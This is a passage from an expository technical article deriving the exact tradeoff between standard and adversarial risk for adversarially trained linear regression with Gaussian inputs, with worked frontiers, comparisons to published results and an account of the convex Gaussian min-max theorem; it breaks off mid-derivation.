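# The exact robustness–accuracy tradeoff in adversarially trained Gaussian linear regression

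## The regression model, the attacker and the two risks

Linear regression predicts a number, called the label, as a weighted sum of measured inputs. Adversarial training aims to keep such a model, or a larger one such as a neural network, accurate when somebody tampers with its inputs. Ordinary training minimises the average error on the training examples, whereas adversarial training minimises the average error after an imagined attacker has changed each example in the most harmful way that a fixed limit allows. Adversarially trained models usually withstand attacks better than ordinary ones, but they are often less accurate on unaltered inputs. Researchers mostly measure this loss of accuracy by experiment for neural networks, but they can calculate it for linear regression with Gaussian inputs.

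### Where the question came from

The question arose in image classification. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, against an attacker who could change every pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range. Ordinary training gave 92.20% accuracy on clean images and 0.00% under attack. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 41.93% but lowered clean accuracy to 79.57%. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, found a similar tradeoff on CIFAR-10, with clean accuracy falling from 95.2% to 87.3% and accuracy under attack rising from 3.5% to 45.8%.

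The two groups explained the loss differently. Tsipras and colleagues constructed a classification problem in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust, even with infinite data. In their experiments, adversarial training improved clean accuracy when examples were few, most clearly on handwritten digits, but reduced it when the training set was larger. Raghunathan and colleagues constructed a problem in which the best predictor is both accurate and robust, yet adversarial training does worse than ordinary training until it has enough examples. On subsets of CIFAR-10, they found that the gap shrank with more data. On handwritten digits they found no lasting loss of accuracy, and they attributed the disagreement with the earlier result to a different initialisation (the weights from which training starts). This makes the tradeoff hard to explain from experiments on networks, because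 the objective, the amount of data and the quality of the optimisation all affect the outcome together.

Those accuracy figures are now out of date, but the tradeoff remains. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained image classifiers, the newest from 2024, with ordinary classifiers of the same or similar design. The average loss of clean accuracy was 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 for the 8/255 attack, 8.5 points on the larger ImageNet collection and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The most robust CIFAR-10 model reached 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% under attack, far better than anything from 2018, but the best ordinary model scored 99.5% on clean images. The cause of the tradeoff is still disputed. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes disagreement over how training should treat examples near the boundary between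 classes, and proposes its own explanation.

*Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020) uses a model simple enough to solve, which makes it possible to separate the candidate causes of the tradeoff. Adversarial training of a linear model is a convex problem, so it has no false minima where an optimiser could get stuck, and unlucky starting weights cannot explain the tradeoff. With unlimited data, any tradeoff that remains must come from the two objectives themselves. One can then reduce the amount of data and calculate what changes.

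The calculation compares only linear predictors, and this kind of restriction may cause some of the tradeoff in other problems. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, proved that when classifiers may take any shape, the boundary of a robust classifier stays within a certain distance of the best ordinary classifier's boundary, and that this distance shrinks as the attacker's budget does. Their theorem concerns classification and measures accuracy by that distance, so it does not contradict the regression results, but it is a reason not to assume that those results hold for all models. The assumption of Gaussian inputs is less of a concern. Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, cite work showing that formulas derived for Gaussian data also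 predict how learning methods behave on other data, although they do not prove this for adversarial training.

### The model and its scaling

Each example consists of an input x, a list of p numbers, and a label y. The p numbers are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, which statisticians write as x ~ N(0, I_p). A fixed but unknown list of p coefficients, θ₀, links the label to the input:

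y = x·θ₀ + w

Here x·θ₀ is the sum of the products of matching entries of x and θ₀, and w is normal noise with mean 0 and variance σ₀². The learner sees n such examples, chooses a coefficient vector θ, and predicts x·θ for a new input x. The error on one example is the squared residual, (y − x·θ)².

The theory describes the proportional limit, in which n and p both tend to infinity while the sample ratio δ = n/p stays fixed. In a textbook limit, where p is fixed and n grows, the learner eventually recovers θ₀ and the effect of limited data vanishes. That effect persists in the proportional limit, since a sample ratio of 2, for example, means two examples per coefficient however large the problem gets. When δ is below 1, the model is overparameterised, meaning it has more coefficients than examples. The signal strength V² is the limit of ‖θ₀‖²/p, where ‖θ₀‖ is the Euclidean length of θ₀, and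 the noise level σ² is the limit of σ₀²/p. Dividing by p keeps signal and noise comparable as the dimension grows.

The attacker may add to x any vector u of length at most ε, the budget. The squared length of x averages p, so x has length close to √p. A budget of 0.5 is therefore about 1.6% of the input's length when p = 1,000, and 0.05% when p = 1,000,000. But the prediction x·θ varies from one input to another with standard deviation ‖θ‖, and the attacker can move it by up to ε‖θ‖. With a budget of 0.5, that is half a standard deviation for either value of p.

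This is because the attacker puts the whole perturbation in the one direction that affects the prediction, while a random perturbation of length ε is spread over p directions and typically moves the prediction by only about ε‖θ‖/√p. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) draws the same contrast for Gaussian regression. The extra error over the best ordinary predictor shrinks like 1/√p if the measure of robustness ignores even a small fixed share of the possible perturbations, but a gap remains in the true worst case, however large p is.

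### The attacker's best move

The attacker moves last, knowing the input, the label and the learner's coefficients. Write r = y − x·θ for the residual before the attack. Adding u to the input changes it to r − u·θ, so u matters only through the single number u·θ. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, uses this to give a short solution. As u ranges over all vectors of length at most ε, the number u·θ takes every value between −ε‖θ‖ and +ε‖θ‖ and no others. The attacker therefore has to pick a number s in that interval to make (r − s)² as large as possible. The best choice is the endpoint whose sign is opposite to that of r, because it pushes the residual further from zero. In terms of the input, the worst perturbation is

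u* = −ε · sign(r) · θ/‖θ‖

and the squared error after the attack is

(|r| + ε‖θ‖)²

Javanmard and colleagues derive the same formula with a longer argument that uses constrained optimisation. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) extends it to attackers limited by some other norm (another way of measuring length). A matching "dual" norm of θ then replaces ‖θ‖ in the formula.

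An example with two features illustrates the formula. Let θ = (3, 4), which has length 5, and let x = (1, 1) with label 9. The prediction is 7, the residual is 2 and the squared error is 4. An attacker with budget 0.1 subtracts 0.1 × (3/5, 4/5) = (0.06, 0.08) from the input. The prediction drops to 3 × 0.94 + 4 × 0.92 = 6.5, the residual grows to 2.5 and the squared error grows to 6.25, which is (2 + 0.1 × 5)². If the attacker had added the same vector, the prediction would have risen to 7.5 and the squared error would have fallen to 2.25. A perturbation at right angles to θ, such as (0.08, −0.06), leaves the prediction at 7.

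The formula turns adversarial training into an ordinary minimisation, with no attacker left in it. The learner picks the θ that minimises

(1/n) Σ (|yᵢ − xᵢ·θ| + ε‖θ‖)²

where the sum runs over the n training examples. With ε = 0 this is least squares. With ε above zero, long coefficient vectors cost more, and this brings the method close to a much older one. Ridge regression minimises the average squared residual plus a penalty λ‖θ‖², where the user sets λ; a larger λ gives shorter coefficients, which follow the noise in the training data less closely. Expanding the attacked error gives r² + 2ε|r|‖θ‖ + ε²‖θ‖². Without the middle term this would be ridge regression with λ = ε². The middle term makes the pull towards short coefficients stronger when the residuals are large.

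Ribeiro and colleagues used adversarial training and ridge regression to fit linear models to records of 442 diabetes patients. The two methods gave very similar coefficients over much of the range of penalties and budgets. The clearest difference came at large budgets, where adversarial training sets every coefficient to exactly zero, while ridge regression only approaches zero as its penalty grows.

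### Two risks and two budgets

Standard risk (SR) is the expected squared error on a fresh, untouched example, divided by p. Adversarial risk (AR) is the same quantity after the attacker has moved the fresh input by at most the test budget, ε_test:

SR(θ) = (1/p) E[(y − x·θ)²]

AR(θ) = (1/p) E[(|y − x·θ| + ε_test‖θ‖)²]

The division by p is there because squared labels grow in proportion to p in this scaling, and without it both risks would tend to infinity. (The 2020 paper puts a factor of ½ in front of the loss but leaves it out of its formulas for the two risks. It also uses the letter δ for the perturbation as well as for the sample ratio.)

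In the definition of AR, the attacker changes x but y remains the label of the original input, so even the true coefficients θ₀ have a larger prediction error under attack. Letting the label change with the input gives a different problem with different answers.

The size of this effect is easy to underrate. Take V = σ = 1 and ε_test = 0.5, the values Javanmard and colleagues use for their main plot. Under θ₀ the residual is pure noise, so SR is 1. The average absolute value of a normal variable with mean 0 is about 0.80 standard deviations, so AR comes to 1 + 2 × 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.25 = 2.05. A predictor that ignores the input and always answers zero has nothing to attack, and both of its risks equal V² + σ² = 2. Under attack, then, it beats the truth. Halving the true coefficients does better still:

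| Coefficients | SR | AR |
|---|---|---|
| θ₀ | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| ½θ₀ | 1.25 | 1.76 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The vector ½θ₀ has lower standard and adversarial risk than the zero vector. The choice between θ₀ and ½θ₀ depends on how much weight one gives to adversarial risk. A pair (SR, AR) lies on the Pareto frontier if no available alternative lowers one risk without raising the other. The pair for θ₀ is on the frontier because every other vector has a higher standard risk, while the pair for the zero vector is not, since ½θ₀ lowers both risks.

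The training budget is the ε in the learner's minimisation, and the learner can tune it much like λ in ridge regression. It need not equal the test budget ε_test, which is the size of the attacks one expects to face. Someone expecting attacks of size 0.5 can train with ε = 0.2 or 0.9 if that gives a better pair of risks.

### Three curves

For a fixed test budget, one can draw three curves in the plane of SR and AR that differ in how the coefficients are chosen.

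The unlimited-data frontier is the Pareto frontier over all coefficient vectors. These include vectors such as ½θ₀, which a learner with finite data could not compute because it doesn't know θ₀ exactly. Javanmard and colleagues call this curve the fundamental tradeoff, and no linear predictor can get below it.

The limited-data frontier is the best tradeoff an estimator can achieve, where an estimator is any rule for turning n examples into coefficients. For a fair comparison, each estimator has to be judged over a range of possible θ₀, for instance all those of a given length. Otherwise, a rule that ignores the data and always returns the same vector would look unbeatable if that vector happened to suit θ₀.

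The training curve consists of the pairs (SR, AR) that adversarial training produces as its training budget increases from zero.

Adversarial training is an estimator, so its curve cannot pass below the limited-data frontier, which cannot pass below the unlimited-data frontier. A gap between the adversarial training curve and the unlimited-data frontier can therefore mean that n examples are too few for any estimator to do better, or that adversarial training uses them poorly. Distinguishing between these explanations requires knowing the limited-data frontier, which is the hardest of the three curves to find.

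## The best possible tradeoff with unlimited data

With unlimited data, a learner can estimate θ₀ to any precision, so the remaining problem is which coefficient vector to choose. The solution uses an exact formula for each risk and a short geometric argument.

### The exact risks

Take any fixed coefficient vector θ and draw a fresh example. Substituting the model for y gives the residual

r = y − x·θ = w − x·(θ − θ₀)

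The noise w is normal with variance σ₀². The entries of x are independent standard normals, so x·(θ − θ₀) is normal with variance ‖θ − θ₀‖². The two terms are independent, which makes r normal with mean 0 and variance σ₀² + ‖θ − θ₀‖². Dividing by p gives the standard risk:

SR(θ) = σ₀²/p + ‖θ − θ₀‖²/p

For the adversarial risk, expand the attacked error (|r| + ε_test‖θ‖)² and average each term. The average of r² is p times SR, and ε_test²‖θ‖² is a constant. That leaves 2ε_test‖θ‖ times the average of |r|. For a standard normal variable z, the average of |z| is 2/√(2π) times the integral of z·exp(−z²/2) from zero to infinity. That integral equals 1, so the average is √(2/π), or about 0.798. A normal variable with a different standard deviation has a mean absolute value of 0.798 times that standard deviation. Writing c for √(2/π),

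AR(θ) = SR(θ) + ε_test²‖θ‖²/p + 2c · ε_test · (‖θ‖/√p) · √SR(θ)

Javanmard and colleagues state these two formulas as Lemma 3.1. The formulas are exact and hold in any dimension. In the proportional limit, σ₀²/p becomes σ².

The last term in AR exists because the attacker knows the sign of the residual. Suppose the attacker moved the prediction by ε_test‖θ‖ but had to guess whether to push it up or down. The guess would be wrong half the time, so the cross term would average to zero, leaving SR + ε_test²‖θ‖²/p. For θ₀ with V = σ = 1 and ε_test = 0.5, the guessing attacker raises the error from 1 to 1.25, while the informed attacker raises it to 2.05, so knowing the sign accounts for 0.80 of the 1.05 increase.

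Assuming normal inputs matters here mainly because it makes c, the ratio of the mean absolute residual to the residual's standard deviation, the same for every θ. With other inputs, this ratio could vary with θ, and the formula would then depend on more than a distance and a length.

### Every frontier point is a shrunken copy of the truth

SR depends on θ only through its distance from θ₀. AR increases with that distance and also with the length of θ. Any change that brings θ closer to θ₀ and makes it shorter therefore lowers both risks.

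This is enough to find the frontier. Split θ into a part along θ₀ and a part at right angles to it. By Pythagoras's theorem, removing the right-angled part reduces both the distance and the length, so what is left is a multiple kθ₀. If k is above 1, then θ₀ itself is both closer and shorter. If k is negative, reversing its sign keeps the length the same and reduces the distance. Only values of k from 0 to 1 survive, and for these the risks are

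SR = σ² + V²(1 − k)²

AR = SR + ε_test²V²k² + 2c · ε_test · Vk · √SR

AR is a convex function of k, with its minimum at some k*. Reducing k from 1 to k* lowers AR but raises SR, and reducing it further raises both. The unlimited-data frontier therefore consists only of the vectors kθ₀ with k between k* and 1.

One can also eliminate k and write the curve directly. Let d = √(SR − σ²), the amount by which shrinking has moved the coefficients, in units where θ₀ has length V. Then

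AR = SR + ε_test²(V − d)² + 2c · ε_test · (V − d) · √SR

for d between 0 and (1 − k*)V.

Javanmard and colleagues reach the same curve by a different route. They minimise the weighted sum λ·SR + AR, where λ ≥ 0 says how much standard risk matters. Both risks are convex functions of θ, so varying λ from zero to infinity traces the frontier. At λ = 0 only adversarial risk counts, and as λ grows the solution approaches θ₀. They write the shrinkage factor as k = 1/(1 + γ). Setting the derivative of the weighted sum to zero gives their Proposition 3.2:

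γ = (ε_test² + c · ε_test · A) / (1 + λ + c · ε_test/A)

A = (1/V) · √((1 + γ)²σ² + γ²V²)

Here A is the typical size of the residual divided by the typical size of the prediction. Since γ and A depend on each other, the equations can be solved by repeated substitution, which converges quickly. For example, when σ = V = 1, ε_test = 0.5 and λ = 1 (equal weight on the two risks), starting from γ = 0 gives A = 1 and a new γ of 0.271. Further rounds give 0.333 and 0.348, and the sequence converges to 0.354. At this limit, k is 0.739, the standard risk is 1.068 and the adversarial risk is 1.814.

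The weight λ is also the steepness of the frontier at the chosen point. At λ = 1, a small further reduction in AR increases SR by the same amount.

### A worked frontier

Evaluating the formulas along the whole curve for σ = V = 1 and ε_test = 0.5 gives:

| k | SR | AR | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 2.048 | infinite |
| 0.9 | 1.010 | 1.934 | 4.90 |
| 0.8 | 1.040 | 1.851 | 1.72 |
| 0.7 | 1.090 | 1.796 | 0.70 |
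| 0.6 | 1.160 | 1.766 | 0.23 |
| 0.517 | 1.233 | 1.758 | 0 |

The vector ½θ₀, which looked good in the earlier comparison with θ₀ and the zero vector, is very slightly off the frontier. Its standard risk is 1.2500 and its adversarial risk is 1.7585, and both are lower at k = 0.517.

The increase in standard risk needed to lower adversarial risk varies greatly along the curve. Shrinking the true coefficients by a tenth raises SR by 0.010 and lowers AR by 0.114, a reduction more than eleven times the increase. Going from k = 0.6 to k = 0.517, which gives the most robust linear predictor, raises SR by 0.073 and lowers AR by only 0.007.

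A first-order expansion explains the cheap start. Write h = 1 − k for the amount of shrinkage, and suppose there is some noise. For small h,

SR ≈ σ² + V²h²

AR ≈ AR(θ₀) − 2ε_test · V · (ε_test · V + cσ) · h

The true coefficients θ₀ minimise SR, so a small move of size h away from them raises SR only in proportion to h². But they don't minimise AR, which falls in proportion to h. With h = 0.01 in the worked case, SR rises by 0.0001 and AR falls by about 0.013. Near θ₀, the reduction in AR is therefore proportional to the square root of the increase in SR, which makes the frontier vertical at θ₀.

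The saving has two sources. A shorter coefficient vector limits how far the attacker can move the prediction, which gives the ε_test·V inside the bracket. The cσ comes from the cross term, where that same distance multiplies the size of the residual. At θ₀ the residual is pure noise. Shrinking adds an independent error, but the two combine through their squares, so a small added error hardly changes the size of the residual.

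### Changing the test budget

A larger test budget moves the frontier upwards, since every nonzero predictor does worse against a stronger attacker. It also stretches the curve to the right, because the most robust predictor shrinks more. For σ = V = 1:

| Test budget | k* | SR at k* | AR at k* | AR of θ₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.959 | 1.002 | 1.081 | 1.082 |
| 0.25 | 0.780 | 1.048 | 1.405 | 1.461 |
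| 0.5 | 0.517 | 1.233 | 1.758 | 2.048 |
| 0.75 | 0.195 | 1.648 | 1.969 | 2.759 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.000 | 2.000 | 3.596 |

At a budget of 0.05, the tradeoff is tiny. The attack adds 0.082 to the error of θ₀, and the best possible shrinkage removes about 2% of that. At a budget of 0.5, it removes 28% of the error the attack adds. For small budgets, the reduction in AR and the increase in SR at k* are both close to c²ε_test²σ², so halving a small budget shrinks the frontier to about a quarter of its width and height.

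At the bottom of the table the most robust predictor is the one that always answers zero. To find where this begins, look at the slope of AR at k = 0. A small positive k makes the prediction slightly better, which reduces AR at a rate of 2V², and gives the attacker some leverage, which raises AR at a rate of 2c·ε_test·V·√(σ² + V²). Because AR is convex in k, zero is the minimum as soon as the second rate is at least as large as the first. That happens when

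ε_test ≥ √(π/2) · V/√(σ² + V²)

For σ = V = 1 the threshold is 0.886. As the budget approaches it from below, the γ in Proposition 3.2 with λ = 0 grows without limit, and above it the proposition's equations have no finite solution. Their derivation divides by the length of θ, so it excludes the zero vector, which has to be checked separately. A positive weight λ on standard risk makes the threshold (1 + λ) times as large, so the switch to zero happens at a larger budget.

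The threshold above agrees with a result about training data. Ribeiro and colleagues proved that the zero vector solves adversarial training exactly when the training budget is at least ‖Xᵀy‖/‖y‖₁, where X is the table of training inputs, y is the list of labels and ‖y‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values. As the number of examples n grows with the dimension fixed, ‖Xᵀy‖/n tends to ‖θ₀‖ and ‖y‖₁/n tends to c times the standard deviation of the labels, so the ratio tends to this threshold. The agreement is expected, because with unlimited data the average attacked error on the training examples equals the expected attacked error on new examples.

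The square of V/√(σ² + V²) is R², the share of the variance in the labels that the inputs explain. The zero predictor is the most robust whenever R² is at most 2ε_test²/π, which is about 0.16 for an attack budget of 0.5. When the inputs explain so little, using them makes the predictor less robust, even if the learner knows the true relationship perfectly.

### Changing the noise

Only the ratio σ/V matters for the amount of shrinkage, since multiplying both by the same factor rescales the two risks and leaves k unchanged. With V = 1 and a test budget of 0.5, the most robust k falls steadily as the noise increases:

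| σ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2.3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k* | 1 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0 |

The first entry has no tradeoff. Without noise, θ₀ has the lowest standard risk, which is zero, and also the lowest adversarial risk, so the frontier is a single point.

The expansion near θ₀ shows why. Without noise, the residual of θ₀ is zero, so the attacker has no existing error to enlarge. Shrinking θ₀ by a small fraction h limits how far the attacker can move the prediction, which lowers AR by about 2ε_test²V²h. But it also creates a residual of typical size Vh, which raises AR by about 2c·ε_test·V²h through the cross term. AR can therefore fall to first order in h only if ε_test exceeds c = √(2/π), about 0.798.

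Above that budget, the noise-free problem has an explicit solution. AR becomes a quadratic function of k, and its minimum is at

k* = (1 − c · ε_test) / (1 − 2c · ε_test + ε_test²)

This formula applies until the budget reaches 1/c = √(π/2), about 1.253, where k* becomes zero. Most of the change from keeping the true coefficients to discarding them happens over a narrow range of budgets, with k* equal to 0.75 at a budget of 0.9, exactly 0.5 at 1, and 0.27 at 1.1. At a budget of 1, θ₀ and the zero vector both have adversarial risk V², while ½θ₀ has a lower risk of 0.90V².

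Xing, Zhang and Cheng (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression*, derived the two thresholds and the formulas for both risks in this case. Their data may contain noise, but they measure the error against x·θ₀, the part of the label that the inputs determine, rather than the label y. The calculation is therefore the same as if σ were zero. They remark that the version with noisy labels has similar properties. That version is still convex and still has a budget beyond which the zero predictor is best, but it has no lower threshold.

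When the error includes any noise, AR falls to first order as k drops below 1, so a tradeoff exists at every positive budget. The tradeoff can be small. With V = 1, σ = 0.1 and a budget of 0.5, moving from θ₀ to the most robust predictor lowers AR from 0.340 to 0.322 and raises SR from 0.0100 to 0.0148. Both changes shrink towards zero as the noise does, so the tradeoff curve contracts smoothly to a single point.

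Whether a tradeoff exists at small budgets thus depends on what the predictor is for. Forecasts of individual outcomes are judged against y, including its noise, so someone making them should shrink. Someone estimating the average outcome for a given input can use the measure of Xing and colleagues, and has no reason to shrink until the budget passes 0.798.

Tsipras and colleagues disagree with Raghunathan and colleagues about whether accuracy and robustness conflict in principle. In the regression model, the two goals may or may not conflict, depending on the noise and the adversary's budget.

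### Unequal inputs

Shrinkage is uniform when the inputs are independent and have equal variance. Xing and colleagues also solved the case of correlated inputs or unequal variances, again for the noise-free error. The most robust vector then has the same form as the ridge regression solution with unlimited data. In a direction where the inputs have variance s, its coefficient is the true one times s/(s + λ), where λ is now a ridge penalty that depends on the budget, the covariance and θ₀. With a penalty of 0.1, for example, the coefficient keeps 91% of its value in a direction with variance 1 but only half in a direction with variance 0.1.

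This is because the attacker's budget is the same in all directions. An input that barely varies contributes little to accuracy, but its coefficient lets the attacker shift the prediction as much as any other coefficient of that size. When all variances are equal, these factors are equal too, and the solution is again a multiple of θ₀.

### When a tradeoff is only a constant factor

Dohmatob and Scetbon (2024), in *Precise Accuracy / Robustness Tradeoffs in Regression*, divide problems into those with a tradeoff and those without one, and their division seems at first to contradict the exact curve. They start from the same formula for AR, but then drop the cross term. For inputs of equal variance this leaves

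proxy = SR + ε_test²‖θ‖²/p

which is the risk under the attacker who has to guess the sign of the residual. The true adversarial risk is never below the proxy and never more than 1 + c, or about 1.8, times as large. In exchange for this loss of precision, their method works for any covariance and for attackers limited by any norm.

The proxy is easy to minimise. For equal variances and a Euclidean attacker, the minimum is at k = 1/(1 + ε_test²). They then ask how robust a predictor can be if its coefficients must stay within some fraction t of the true ones, meaning that ‖θ − θ₀‖ is at most t‖θ₀‖. The minimiser of the proxy meets this condition when

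t ≥ ε_test²/(1 + ε_test²)

They call the right-hand side the "free lunch" threshold. Above it, some predictor meets the accuracy requirement and has an adversarial risk within a constant factor of the lowest possible. Below it, their bound on the best adversarial risk is, up to a constant factor, σ² + V²(t² + (1 − t)²ε_test²) when one divides by p. (The statement of their theorem has min(ε_test², 1) in place of ε_test². Their proof gives ε_test², and this must be right, since at t = 0 the only candidate is θ₀, whose risk grows with the square of the budget.)

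In the worked case, the free-lunch threshold is 0.2, which corresponds to k = 0.8 and SR = 1.040. The exact adversarial risk (AR) there is 1.851, about 5% above the minimum of 1.758. This is optimal under their theorem, but a tradeoff remains on the exact frontier, where removing the last 5% would raise SR from 1.040 to 1.233. The two results are consistent because "no tradeoff" in their sense means that any remaining tradeoff changes AR by at most a constant factor.

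The approximation is a less reliable guide to how much to shrink. At a budget of 0.5, it gives k = 0.8 for every noise level, whereas the exact k* falls from 1 to 0 as σ rises from 0 to 2.3. With no noise, the true coefficients are optimal and have an adversarial risk of 0.25V². Shrinking them to 0.8θ₀ raises it to 0.33V² and also increases the standard risk. Dohmatob and Scetbon describe the constants as "completely harmless" for their analysis. That is fair for the orders of magnitude they study, but the constants determine whether there is any tradeoff in the noise-free problem and where the frontier ends in the noisy one.

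They also conclude that, for equal variances, θ₀ is close to the most robust choice for budgets up to 1 and the zero vector is close to it for budgets above 1. This approximation can be loose. For σ = V = 1 and a budget of 1, the exact formulas give θ₀ an adversarial risk of 3.596, which is 1.8 times the zero vector's risk of 2. That ratio is the largest discrepancy between the proxy and the true risk that their bound permits.

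Their distinction matters more when the variances are very unequal. They consider inputs whose variances decay as a power law, with squared true coefficients that decay in the same order but with a separate exponent. If the exponent for the squared coefficients is above 1, θ₀ is within a constant factor of the most robust predictor against small attacks. If it is 1 or less, then for suitably chosen small budgets and little noise, some predictor has an adversarial risk close to zero, while sufficiently accurate predictors, including θ₀, do not, and no constant factor bounds the ratio between their risks. With equal variances and a fixed budget, the ratio between the adversarial risk of θ₀ and the minimum stays bounded, so most of what happens is visible only in the exact calculation.

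*Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* uses the same infinite-data approach to derive tradeoff frontiers for an attacker who perturbs the distribution of the data instead of each input separately.

### From the frontier to a learner

Using a point on the frontier requires the factor k and the vector θ₀. The factor depends only on the budget, the ratio σ/V and the chosen weight λ. The p entries of θ₀ are unknown in practice, but the derivation treats them as known.

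Rescaling an estimate cannot fully correct an error in those numbers. Suppose that σ = V = 1, the test budget is 0.5, and the learner's estimate is θ₀ plus an error. The error is at right angles to θ₀ and has a quarter of its squared length. It raises AR by increasing both the length of the estimate and its distance from θ₀. The estimate has a standard risk of 1.25 and an adversarial risk of 2.56, compared with 1.00 and 2.05 for θ₀. Halving the estimate lowers AR to 1.90 but raises standard risk to 1.31. Both risks are still higher than those of ½θ₀, because rescaling shrinks the error and θ₀ by the same factor.

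Javanmard and colleagues prove that adversarial training approaches the unlimited-data frontier as the sample ratio δ tends to infinity, but some estimation error remains at any fixed ratio. The two risk formulas still apply to a trained vector because a fresh test example is independent of the training data. They depend only on the vector's length and its distance from θ₀. Both quantities vary with δ, which the calculation so far has not included.

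## Exact limits when data are limited

With a finite sample ratio δ, the vector θ̂ produced by adversarial training depends on the random training data. Its distance from θ₀ and its length determine both risks, so drawing the training curve requires two limits for each training budget, α² = lim ‖θ̂ − θ₀‖²/p and s² = lim ‖θ̂‖²/p.

There is no formula for θ̂, and each of its p entries depends on all the training data. But in the proportional limit, α and s stop being random. Two training sets of the same size will give different coefficients, yet the two vectors will have nearly the same length and lie at nearly the same distance from θ₀. Formally, ‖θ̂ − θ₀‖²/p converges in probability to α², which means that for any positive tolerance, the probability that the two differ by more than the tolerance tends to zero.

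### The convex Gaussian min-max theorem

Javanmard and colleagues find the two limits with the convex Gaussian min-max theorem, which comes from Thrampoulidis, Oymak and Hassibi (2014), in *The Gaussian Min-Max Theorem in the Presence of Convexity*. The theorem is about problems in which one vector, z, minimises an expression and another, b, maximises it. Let X be a table of n × p independent standard normal numbers, and let g and h be lists of n and p such numbers. The theorem compares

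Φ = min over z, max over b, of b·Xz + f(z, b)

φ = min over z, max over b, of ‖z‖ g·b + ‖b‖ h·z + f(z, b)

Φ is the value of the primary problem, the one of interest, and φ is the value of the auxiliary problem. With 2,000 examples and 1,000 inputs, the primary problem contains two million random numbers and the auxiliary problem contains 3,000. More importantly, the auxiliary problem has no matrix coupling every entry of b to every entry of z. Its random part depends only on the lengths of z and b and on their inner products with two random vectors.

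The theorem assumes that z and b range over closed, bounded sets and that f is continuous. Then for every number q,

P(Φ < q) ≤ 2 · P(φ ≤ q)

If the two sets are also convex, and f is convex in z and concave in b, then

P(Φ > q) ≤ 2 · P(φ ≥ q)

Both inequalities hold for any n and p. If φ is almost certain to lie close to some value, then so is Φ.

The first inequality goes back to work by Yehoram Gordon in the 1980s. For fixed z and b, the term b·Xz is normal with variance ‖z‖²‖b‖², while the random part of the auxiliary problem has twice that variance. Gordon's comparison makes the variances equal by adding ‖z‖‖b‖ times one more standard normal number to the primary problem. Now take two choices, (z, b) and (z′, b′). The covariance between their values is larger in the modified primary problem than in the auxiliary one by

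(‖z‖‖z′‖ − z·z′)(‖b‖‖b′‖ − b·b′)

This is never negative, and it is zero when z = z′. So the values at different z rise and fall together more closely in the modified primary problem, and minimising over z is less likely to find an unusually low one. Dropping the added term recovers the original problem. The extra number is negative half the time, and it can then only have lowered the value, which accounts for the factor of 2.

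For example, the smallest singular value of X is the smallest length that Xz can have when z has length 1. For n > p, the auxiliary problem has the value ‖g‖ − ‖h‖, which is close to √n − √p, or about 13 with 2,000 examples and 1,000 inputs. The theorem shows that the singular value falls below √n − √p − t with probability at most 4exp(−t²/4). It gives no matching upper bound here because the vectors of length 1 form a sphere, which is not a convex set.

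Convexity lets one swap the minimum and maximum in the primary problem without changing its value. −Φ is then a min-max problem with the roles of z and b exchanged, so Gordon's inequality gives a lower bound on −Φ and therefore an upper bound on Φ. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) likewise states that lower bounds always carry over from the auxiliary problem, and that upper bounds do too if the problem is convex. Thrampoulidis and colleagues credit Mihailo Stojnic with the idea of combining Gordon's inequality with convexity.

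The third part of the theorem concerns α, the length of the vector that attains the minimum. Suppose that the best z in the auxiliary problem has a length close to α, and that any z of a clearly different length gives a clearly higher objective value. The vectors whose length clearly differs from α do not form a convex set, but the lower bound does not require convexity. It therefore implies that the minimum of the primary problem over these vectors is at least the higher value. The upper bound implies that the minimum over all vectors is close to the auxiliary minimum, which is lower. The solution of the primary problem must therefore have a length close to α.

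### From the training loss to five scalars

Adversarial training minimises the average of (|rᵢ| + ε‖θ‖)², where rᵢ is the residual on training example i. In this form the data matrix sits inside absolute values, and the theorem does not apply. Javanmard and colleagues first change variables to z = (θ − θ₀)/√p, whose length is the quantity they are after. They then introduce the rescaled residuals vᵢ = rᵢ/√p as separate unknowns. If w is the list of noise terms, the model requires v = w/√p − Xz. A list of multipliers b, one for each training example, enforces this equation:

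min over z and v, max over b, of (1/√p) b·(Xz − w/√p + v) + (1/2p) Σ (|vᵢ| + ε‖θ‖/√p)²

with θ = θ₀ + √p·z. If v violated the equation, the maximum over b would be infinite, so the solution is the same as before. (Where the paper expands this square, the last term lacks a factor of n in several places, but the later steps use the correct form.)

The proof removes the attacker's maximisation, then adds another so that X appears only in the term b·Xz, as the theorem requires. The remaining terms are jointly convex in z and v, and linear in b. The theorem also requires bounded sets, so the proof limits the lengths of z and b to constants large enough not to affect the asymptotic solution.

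Replacing b·Xz gives the auxiliary problem, which still minimises over n + p unknowns and maximises over n others. The proof removes these unknowns in stages.

The auxiliary problem depends on the vector b only through its length and its inner product with ‖z‖g − w/√p + v. The best b points along that vector, so only its length, β, remains to be optimized. The entries of ‖z‖g − w/√p are independent and normal, with variance ‖z‖² + σ². At the solution this variance is α² + σ², the standard risk. So for each training example, the auxiliary problem contains a random number distributed like the residual on a new example.

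The vector z is harder to remove because the loss depends on the lengths of both θ and z. The proof rewrites the loss in terms of its slopes in z, using the convex conjugate. Once the length γ of the slope vector is fixed, the best directions for that vector and for z are known, and the only remaining variables are γ and α.

Two more scalars, τ_g and τ_h, come from writing a length as a minimum:

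‖x‖ = min over τ > 0 of ‖x‖²/(2τ) + τ/2

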